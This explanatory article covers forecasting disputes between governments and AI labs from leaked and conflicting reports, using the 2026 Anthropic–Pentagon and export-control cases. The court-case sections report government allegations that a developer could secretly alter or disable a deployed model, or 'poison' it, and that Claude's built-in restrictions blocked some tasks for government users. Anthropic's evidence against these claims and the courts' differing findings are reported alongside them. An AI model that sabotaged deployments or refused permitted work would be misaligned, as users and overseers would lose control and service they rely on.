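# Forecasting the outcome of conflicts between governments and AI labs from leaked and contradictory reports

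## Government–lab conflicts and the reports forecasters work from

A government–lab conflict is a dispute in which a state body tries to make an AI developer do, stop or accept something, and the developer can resist, bargain or sue. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had two such conflicts with the US government in 2026, one over military use of Claude and one over foreign access to its newest models. Outsiders learned about much of the bargaining through leaks, in which unnamed sources told reporters about closed talks. Forecasting such a conflict means putting a probability on a definite outcome, such as a signed contract or a lifted ban, using evidence that comes largely from people who want a particular result.

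The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how difficult it is to forecast from contradictory reports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the morning of 4 March: "I think we are very close here." Late on 5 March, hours after Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was back in talks, Michael posted on X that there was "no active @DeptofWar negotiation with @AnthropicAI". Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* later presented the email and the post together.

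Anyone forecasting a deal that evening had the news report and the denial but not the email, which became public later in the month as an exhibit in Anthropic's lawsuit. Both of Michael's statements could be true, since talks can collapse in a day, and 4 March was also the day Anthropic received formal notice of its blacklisting and a bitter internal memo by Amodei reached the press. But the denial didn't show how near a deal had been, which forecasters needed to know to judge whether talks might restart.

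### What each side can do

Governments ordinarily deal with AI labs through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could then have switched to another vendor without making any finding against the company. The district court, which ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, agreed that the department may choose its vendors.

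A supply-chain-risk designation is much harsher. It is a US finding that a vendor endangers government systems, and it bars the vendor from certain federal work. Under the statute the Pentagon first used, section 3252 of title 10, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The bar then covers procurements for national security systems. But when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on X on 27 February, he forbade every military contractor "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later argued in court that his post had no legal effect, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a blog post whose author openly sides with Anthropic. So a question about whether "the ban" will survive could refer to either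 the statutory bar or the much broader one Hegseth announced.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He warned that the Pentagon might otherwise designate the company a risk or, conversely, invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He made a separate threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out, but the government did not sue or prosecute it.

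Export directives restrict access to the product itself. In June 2026 Anthropic received one that suspended access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled both. It said the government had not explained its specific concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), so a forecast of a long ban would have been wrong.

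Informal requests have no legal force, but a lab that grants one may be thinking of the orders that could follow. On 27 June, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. At the time, export limits still partly applied to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

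A lab can respond with refusal, concessions, litigation or public statements, and Anthropic used all four at once. Amodei wrote on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. How much a refusal hurts the government depends on the substitutes available, and here each account suited the side giving it. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, while unnamed insiders told Axios that rival models were months behind for warfare. Anthropic's concessions included dropping most restrictions and offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also promised models at nominal cost during the transition.

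Each side has won in court so far. Anthropic sued on 9 March, got a preliminary injunction on 26 March and won on most claims on 27 August, when the district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In a separate case about a designation under a different rule, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

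Public statements can change the dispute they describe. Michael's memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason, and the district court then used that passage, along with the posts by Trump and Hegseth, as evidence of retaliation.

The instrument a government uses also largely determines what evidence will surface. A section 3252 designation produces a written determination and letters to Congress, which Bloomberg's reporters had seen within days. A lawsuit produces a docket, while a quiet request or an unrenewed contract may produce only leaks.

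### What an attribution tells a reader

An attribution is the wording a news report uses to describe its source, such as "a senior defense official" or "a person familiar with the talks". The reporter and the source negotiate this wording. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources*, a guide for journalists, advises reporters to agree in advance on how the story will describe the source, and to prefer an overly broad description to a misleading one. It also notes that reporters almost always know who their unnamed sources are. A vague attribution may therefore mean that the source needs a lot of protection from being identified, so it is weak evidence that the source knows little.

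Readers of an on-the-record statement know who is speaking and can hold that person to it later, but they still have to work out the speaker's motive. On 5 March Amodei, who had customers and investors to reassure, wrote of "productive conversations" with the Pentagon over the previous several days. That evening Michael denied that any negotiation was active. He had written the memo behind a designation that his department had just announced. Both statements have some value as evidence, but each is partly a bargaining move and may be incomplete.

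An official background briefing looks like a leak and often is closer to a press release. On 5 March Bloomberg, in *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), credited "a senior defense official" with a sentence announcing that the department had "officially informed Anthropic leadership" of the designation. Fortune (2026) printed the same sentence as a Pentagon statement. Here the anonymous label concealed an institution speaking in its own voice, and a reader who counted the official and the statement as two sources would have counted one twice. (The name for this overlap is source dependence: the degree to which two reports rest on the same person or the same earlier report.)

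In a similar case from the June export dispute, Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, attributed the government's explanation, that Anthropic's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities had damaged trust, to "a senior administration official". A reader can tell from this which side the source is on and roughly how senior they are, but not whether they were speaking for the White House, for one faction or out of a private grievance. The same phrase could describe an official leaking on the administration's behalf or one who disagrees with it. Dana Priest, a Washington Post investigative reporter, told MPR News that administrations sometimes give reporters information they do not want to issue officially, perhaps as a trial balloon for a policy, and that dissenting officials also talk because they want to object without losing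 their jobs.

The attribution "a person familiar with the matter" reveals the least about a source. The person could work for either party, or for an investor, a contractor or a law firm, and could have been in the room or heard about it afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) used the phrase for the claim that the US military was still using Claude in operations in Iran, which people on both sides would have known. Axios used a variant, "a source familiar with his thinking", for Hegseth's bottom line that only "all lawful uses" would do. In Reuters' *Why You Should Think Like a Spy While Reading News* (2017), Peter Van Buren, a former State Department officer, recommends asking who could have been in a position to know, and being especially wary of sources who claim to know why a decision maker acted. That is a sound general rule,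 but the Axios claim matched what Hegseth had been saying in public, so it added little, whoever the source was.

When a document is released, forecasters can be sure of its wording but not of why it was selected. The 4 March email is genuine, but Anthropic chose to file it. Claims in sworn filings tend to be narrower and more exact because there is a penalty for lying. Michael's memo of 2 March accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration to the court, Michael traced this to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two remaining restrictions. That is still a real complaint, but it is narrower than the memo's. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reports Michael's objection that Anthropic's witnesses had not faced cross-examination.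 The objection is fair, since lawyers draft declarations and leave out what hurts their side. The safest parts of a court record to rely on are those the opponent had every reason to contest but did not, such as the account of the 24 February meeting by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck.

Better evidence tends to come late. Court documents detailing the negotiators' emails were published around 30 June, almost four months after the last of those emails, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Forecasters who waited for the documents would have made no forecast while it could still be useful. Ignoring unnamed sources is no better. Barton Gellman of the Century Foundation told MPR News that people relying only on official statements would know almost nothing about foreign policy or national security.

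### Probability, base rates, scores and prices

A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an event is. A forecaster who gives 20% to a deal by 30 June also gives 80% to no deal by then. If the deal happens, that alone does not prove the forecaster wrong, because events given a 20% probability should happen one time in five.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Suppose that 4 of 20 earlier procurement fights between an agency and a technology supplier ended in a new agreement within three months, a base rate of 20%. If the supplier sued in six of those fights and three of the six ended in agreement, the base rate for that narrower group is 50%, but it rests on only six cases. The 2026 disputes are hard to match with past cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg that putting the supply-chain label on an American company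 would be unprecedented, and Egan used the same word for the export controls. When no past case matches closely, a forecaster has to use a broader group of less similar cases.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 50 events given a 70% probability, about 35 should happen. If only 25 do, the forecaster was overconfident. A single dispute is not enough to measure calibration, and government–lab conflicts are few, so it helps to also track forecasts on related questions, such as court rulings and agency decisions.

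The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Some publishers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 when stating 70% and 0.30 when stating 100%.

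Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores, where lower is better. If two of ten disputes settle, a forecaster who gives every dispute a 20% chance of settling is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.16. Another forecaster who gives 50% to four disputes, including the two that settle, and 0% to the other six is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.10, because those forecasts separate the disputes that might settle from those that won't. Reading leaks well is useful only if it helps a forecaster make that kind of distinction.

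A prediction market is an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when the Pentagon and Anthropic sign an agreement by a set date, and it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and such purchases push the price up. The implied probability is only approximate. If the best offer to buy is 26 cents and the best offer to sell is 34, the market is consistent with any probability in between. Fees distort the price, as does having money tied up until the contract pays. The price also applies only to the event as defined in the contract's resolution rule, which names the sources that decide whether it happened. After 25 September, one court had struck down a designation of Anthropic and another had upheld a second one, so a contract on whether "the designation"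 would be struck down could have resolved either way, depending on the rule's wording.

The forecaster works in a fixed order, starting with the record of the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute, where later documents allow a check on what reporters printed at the time. The forecaster then sets the question and its resolution rule and estimates the probability before considering any leaks, because a vivid story can easily bias both steps. Next, the forecaster assesses who is probably leaking and why, how reliable the source and the claim are, how far each report should move the estimate (its likelihood ratio), and what to do with conflicting accounts. Market prices come after the leaks because seeing them early tends to pull the estimate toward them. Finally, the forecaster states the forecast, revises it as news arrives and scores it once the outcome is known.

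## Leaks and later documents in the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute of 2026

Axios published four exclusives about the dispute between 15 and 25 February, all based mainly on unnamed sources. The Pentagon acted on 27 February. The lawsuits that followed put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record, so readers can now check most of what Axios printed.

### The threats of February

On 15 February a senior administration official said that the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. "Everything's on the table," the official said, though the military would first need an orderly replacement. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to supporting national security. Private talks continued, and at 10:27 that evening Amodei emailed Michael "a few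 points of clarification" in a thread about next steps, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*.

A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported a more specific threat. A senior Pentagon official said Hegseth was "close" to cutting business ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply-chain risk, which would require anyone who wanted to do business with the military to drop the company. "We are going to make sure they pay a price," the official said. The on-the-record statements were milder. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was reviewing the relationship, and Anthropic described "productive conversations, in good faith".

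Eleven days later Hegseth did what the official had described. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no discussion of a possible supply-chain risk in the record from before the talks became public. It dated Hegseth's first warning to Anthropic to the meeting of 24 February, and Michael did not write the memo justifying the designation until 2 March. Anyone who discounted the Axios report because the Pentagon had made no formal finding would have made a mistake, since the Pentagon made that finding only after Hegseth had acted.

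On 25 February, Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* reported, citing two sources with knowledge of the conversations, that the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. A Lockheed spokesperson confirmed the contact and tied it to "a potential supply chain risk declaration". This was the easiest February leak to check, because a named company outside the negotiation confirmed it almost at once. The reporters cautioned that the request might be brinkmanship, which was fair at the time because asking suppliers a question did not commit the Pentagon to any action.

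The same article repeated the "pay a price" quotation from nine days earlier but attributed it to "a senior Defense official" instead of "a senior Pentagon official", so both labels refer to the same person.

### The meeting of 24 February

Axios and the Associated Press both reported on the meeting between Hegseth and Amodei the day it happened. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* relied on a senior Defense official and at least one other source. The Associated Press's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) relied on a person familiar with the meeting, while a defense official confirmed only that it had taken place. Both articles reported the Friday deadline, the threat of designation and the alternative threat to invoke the Defense Production Act.

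The senior Defense official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", but the other source called it "cordial", with no raised voices, and said Hegseth had praised Claude. The Associated Press source also called it "cordial", which may mean that two people agreed or that one person spoke to both newsrooms.

Sarah Heck's sworn account, which the government did not dispute, fits either description. She recalled Hegseth praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and calling Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then issuing the ultimatum at the end. She also recalled him threatening to stop Anthropic from partnering with any other agency, which neither news story reported. Three days later the president's order covered the whole federal government, so the leaks had understated how far the punishment might reach.

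Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the ultimatum expired, and Hegseth's post followed a little over an hour later. The government never invoked the Defense Production Act.

### The remark about the raid

In the 15 February report, the senior administration official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir, the software firm through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The official said the question implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Axios reported that Hegseth raised the matter again on 24 February and Amodei again denied it.

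Court papers have not settled whether an Anthropic executive disapproved of Claude's use in the operation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a Pentagon software vendor, apparently the same episode. The California court noted that nothing in the record showed whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality of the operation, or something else. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude. The appeals court in Washington gave the episode much more weight, writing that a dispute over an ongoing operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The official was probably right that someone at Anthropic made a comment, but the implied disapproval remains one side's interpretation.

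### The date of the designation

Accounts of the designation date it differently. Axios counted from Hegseth's post of 27 February, while Hornstein, in The Information, dated it to 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter. The Pentagon confirmed the designation publicly on 5 March.

The formal date of the designation is 3 March, which appears on both Hegseth's letter and the underlying determination. The appeals court's order of 8 April, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also gives that date for the determination. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the same date for both documents and adds that the company received the notice on 4 March and the determination on 19 March, ten days after it sued. Hegseth's statement on 27 February, "I am directing the Department of War to designate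 Anthropic", also suggests that the designation came later, because it instructs the department to act.

Anthropic counts the post as part of the decision, which fits its argument that the government punished it before going through the process. The California court accepted much of this argument and treated the post as an unlawful act in its own right. A forecaster scoring a question about a designation "by the end of February" would still have to choose yes or no, and the court papers favour "no".

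### Talks that were "very close"

Michael sent his email of 4 March, quoted earlier, the morning after Hegseth signed the determination. He said he had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the department's attorneys. He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work "as I am running out of time".

Government lawyers argued that the designation was not about Anthropic's speech, because the department kept negotiating after the company's public statements. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, found instead that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic publicly while pursuing private negotiations that might succeed. She thought the record plausibly showed that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal after making an example of the company.

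Bloomberg's report of 5 March that Amodei had resumed talks was therefore right that the two sides had been in contact. But the last of the published emails dates from the 4th, so the talks may already have been over when the story ran. In a statement that day, quoted in Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic "had been having productive conversations", which leaves open whether they were still going on when Michael denied it that evening.

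After Anthropic filed the email in court, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches of a deal". Michael's own words support their view that the two sides were close on the text. But Hegseth, who had already signed the designation, had not agreed, and no deal followed. A negotiator's view that the drafts are close is weak evidence of what his superior will accept.

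### Declarations and emails

On 20 March Anthropic filed two sworn declarations, including one from Heck. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic court filing reveals Pentagon said both sides were "very close"* (2026), she stated that the Pentagon never claimed during the talks that Anthropic wanted an approval role over military operations, and that this claim first appeared in court filings. Michael responded four days later with the account of the December 2025 meeting described above. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

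Heck's statement holds only if read narrowly, as a claim about the phrase "approval role". Anthropic may never have heard that phrase, but it knew of the complaint behind it. The senior administration official complained to Axios on 15 February that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual use cases with Anthropic. By Heck's own account, Hegseth told the company on 24 February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

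The Next Web quoted emails released on 30 June in which Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so "all lawful uses" would not rule it out. He wrote the day before the designation post that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

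These emails support the substance of the February leaks, since they show the sides were stuck on the two uses that unnamed sources had identified. Even the full text does not settle what the tone was. The Next Web described a tense exchange, while Lin called the private negotiations consistently respectful. Michael was certainly harsher in public. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that he had called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" as the deadline approached.

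### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Section 3252 of title 10 defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more generally, and its definition refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

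Section 4713 also requires more process than section 3252. The agency head must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding, or afterwards if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. A supplier can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while a challenge to a section 3252 designation goes to an ordinary trial court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

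The Pentagon's case was about Anthropic's control over its models. Anthropic trains them to refuse some requests, outsiders cannot fully inspect the result, and the company had shown that it would keep its own limits over the customer's objections. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". According to Fortune (2026), he also said on a podcast that a rogue developer might "poison the model". The department later told the court that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery to suit "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract said.

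Anthropic's lawyers answered that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but could not use an anti-sabotage law against a company for its stated positions. Anthropic also submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the military's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence in California. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it.

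In California, Lin's March injunction suspended the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives, and in August she cancelled the designation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and admitted procedural errors. The remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Lin found was based mainly on the company's public criticism.

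The D.C. Circuit saw the same distrust as reasonable, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case ran. That refusal came in the separate Washington case, and the California injunction stayed in force. The Next Web later wrote incorrectly that an appeals court had "reversed" the injunction in April. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows the sequence.

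At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the 2–1 ruling of 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

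The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the split, since a US company enforcing its own terms fits the broader wording more easily. It does not explain the disagreement about speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while Katsas, describing the same few weeks, found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Constantin reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, reading the 2018 law as aimed at hostile states.

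Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to rehear the case.

### What "blacklisted" meant in practice

According to the 16 February leak, military contractors would have to give up Claude altogether, and Hegseth's post ordered exactly that. But according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, his lawyers then told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general licence, contractors could even use it to write software for national security systems unless the department separately told them not to.

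In September two senior officials publicly contradicted each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lin had vacated one designation a week earlier, but the section 4713 designation still stood, so Michael was right about the law. Lutnick was speaking about trust, and his department had no say in the designation.

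As of October, it was unclear whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. On 5 March the department's chief information officer had ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Constantin still gave the 90% figure on 14 October.

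Other evidence pointed to continued use. According to news reports that Anthropic filed in court, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying the company's Mythos model in the spring. The 90% figure covers only classified work and comes from the side that wants to show it can manage without Anthropic. Although it is good evidence of a large shift, it does little to show that use had ended.

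### Which claims held up

The table scores twelve claims. "Held up" means later documents or events confirm the claim as printed, "partly" means they support some of it, and "unresolved" means the record fits more than one reading.

| Date | Claim and attribution | Rival account | Later record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of action | | | | |
| 15 Feb | Pentagon considering ending the relationship (senior administration official, Axios) | Anthropic remained "committed" to national security work | Trump and Hegseth cut ties on 27 Feb | Held up |
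| 16 Feb | Hegseth "close" to designation (senior Pentagon official, Axios) | Anthropic: "productive conversations" | Post on 27 Feb, determination on 3 March | Held up |
| 16 Feb | All military contractors must drop Anthropic (same official) | Government lawyers later described a much narrower bar | Hegseth ordered it; Lin struck it down | Partly |
| 24 Feb | Friday deadline, with two threatened penalties (Axios; person familiar, Klepper and colleagues) | Anthropic: "good-faith conversations" | Heck's undisputed account; designation followed | Held up |
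| 25 Feb | Pentagon asked contractors about reliance on Claude (two sources, Axios) | None | Lockheed confirmed | Held up |
| Reports of progress | | | | |
| 16 Feb | OpenAI, Google and xAI will accept "all lawful use" (senior administration official, Axios) | Another source: much undecided | xAI and OpenAI had deals by early March; Google did not | Partly |
| 5 March | Amodei has resumed talks (Bloomberg) | Michael: no active negotiation | Emails up to 4 March; no deal | Partly |
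| After 20 March | Sides were "within inches of a deal" (people at Anthropic or advising Amodei, Axios) | Hegseth would accept only "all lawful uses" | Michael's "very close" email; no deal | Partly |
| Mood or motive | | | | |
| 15 Feb | Anthropic executive implied disapproval of the raid (senior administration official, Axios) | Anthropic's flat denial | A remark, of unknown meaning | Unresolved |
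| 16 Feb | Defense officials welcomed a public fight (source familiar, Axios) | Pentagon: the issue was troops' needs | Two courts disagree on motive | Unresolved |
| 24 Feb | Meeting "not warm and fuzzy" (senior Defense official, Axios) | "Cordial" (another source) | Heck: praise, then an ultimatum | Unresolved |
| After 20 March | Hegseth's bottom line is "all lawful uses" (source familiar with his thinking, Axios) | Sources on both sides saw a path to a deal | Hegseth's memo of 9 January required that term | Held up |

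Reported threats of action were the most accurate claims, with four of the five proving correct and the fifth overstating only the legal scope. This is probably because the Pentagon could carry out its threats alone, while a deal needed Amodei, Michael and Hegseth to agree at the same time. Reports of progress were accurate about contacts and drafts, but anyone who read them as forecasts of an agreement was wrong. Only one claim about mood or motive proved correct, and it repeated a position Hegseth had put in writing in January.

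Twelve claims from one dispute, most of them from one outlet, are too few to estimate how often such leaks prove accurate. The government also carried out its main threat, which makes leaks of that threat look more reliable. In a dispute where officials backed down, the same kind of leak would have predicted the outcome poorly. Even in this dispute, officials never used the Defense Production Act.

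## Defining the question and making a first estimate

In the days between Hegseth's post of 27 February 2026 and the formal designation, well-informed people could disagree about whether the Pentagon had designated Anthropic. On Manifold (2026), a prediction market that uses play money, one question's creator ruled on the 27th that reports of filed legal paperwork would count as a designation but a tweet would not. Forecasters need this kind of ruling before they read any leaks. Without it, they tend to adopt whatever a source meant by "the ban" or "a deal".

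### The event, the deadline and the deciding source

A clear question identifies one event. Anthropic's two designations are legally separate, and after losing in California the government called them "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). A question about whether the Pentagon's designation will end must therefore either name the statute it concerns or require both designations to end.

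The question's wording also has to cover partial outcomes. A judge can suspend a designation while a lawsuit runs. A court can find procedural errors and send the decision back to the agency while leaving it in force, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. An agency can withdraw one designation and issue another the next day. Newspapers might report any of these as a win for the company, so the question's author should decide in advance which ones count.

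A deadline needs a date, a time and a time zone. According to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, the Commerce Department lifted its June export order on the 30th, and Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model worldwide on 1 July. At the end of 30 June, Commerce had lifted the order but Fable 5 was not yet back worldwide, so a question with that deadline would have resolved differently depending on which event it asked about.

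Press reports or a named document can settle the question. Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?*, a small real-money market, relies on "a consensus of credible reporting". But reporters can disagree even on simple facts. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, dated the California injunction to 27 March, while the court's ruling gives the 26th. Another Manifold question lists documents instead: an entry on the exclusions list at SAM.gov, the federal contracting register, or an official rule, contract clause or procurement memo telling contractors to stop using Anthropic. This is more precise, but officials may hold the document back for weeks, as they did with the Pentagon's written determination. The best rule probably names the document and allows reports from two or three named news organisations to substitute for it.

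Whoever writes the question must also choose between a legal result and a practical one. After the March injunction, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers, so Anthropic could have won every case without selling anything to the Pentagon. Practical effects can come before legal ones. On 27 February, days before Hegseth signed anything, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.

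### Three questions that sound alike

"Will Anthropic get back into government?" could mean that it signs a new Pentagon contract, that the designation is lifted, or that agencies can use Claude. These outcomes have very different probabilities.

In November 2026, FutureSearch put the chance of Anthropic winning a contract at 5%. Its question required a publicly confirmed prime contract worth at least $100 million, with the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, by 21 May 2027. Subcontracts and deals with civilian agencies did not count. The most plausible route was a purchase by the National Security Agency, but the government rarely discloses the value of classified awards, so the question could resolve "no" even if Anthropic won such a contract.

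For the designation, FutureSearch gave an 11% chance of a "yes" by the same date. A "yes" required the section 4713 designation to be formally cancelled and the California ruling against the section 3252 designation to survive any appeal. Accrue's rule is looser because it refers to a single designation and can be met by either a withdrawal or a ruling that strikes it down. Both rules exclude temporary court orders, and Accrue's also excludes workarounds that let agencies use Claude despite the label. In the spring, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026. A temporary order covering both statutes would have been enough for a "no" on Metaculus but would not have counted on Accrue.

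The question of whether agencies could use Claude was the easiest of the three for Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that after the split rulings of March and April, the company was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that by May, administration lawyers were defending the designation in court while officials looked for a way to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence. By November, Anthropic had an agreement with the GSA covering about 500 organisations.

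A forecaster can also check these probabilities against each other. The Pentagon could make an exception and buy from a company it has designated, but that is unusual. Anyone who gives a new Pentagon contract a higher probability than the designation being lifted should be able to explain how the exception would work.

### Whether and when

A report that "a deal is likely" can't be turned into a probability without a deadline. If the deadline is T months away, the simplest estimate assumes that the event has the same chance, h, of happening in each month that it has not yet happened. The chance that it doesn't happen within T months is (1 − h)^T, so the chance that it does is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 10% a month for three months, that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding the three monthly chances would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts the later months' chances even when the event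 has already happened.

The formula also converts a forecast from one deadline to another. On 12 March, traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, put the chance of a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon before 1 May at about 14%. Over those 50 days, that works out to about 9% a month, and at that rate the chance of a deal by 12 September would have been about 42%. Anyone who thought 42% was far too high had a reason to doubt the 14%, or to think that a deal would come quickly or not at all.

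In negotiations, the chance of a deal often falls as time passes without one, so the assumption of a constant rate fails. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the two sides are close, with a 30% chance of signing each month, or that they cannot agree at all. The chance of a deal in the first month is 15%. If that month passes without one, it becomes more likely that the two sides cannot agree, and the chance for the next month falls to about 12%. After three months without a deal, it is below 8%. The chance of a deal within the first three months is 33%, compared with 39% if the monthly chance stayed at 15%.

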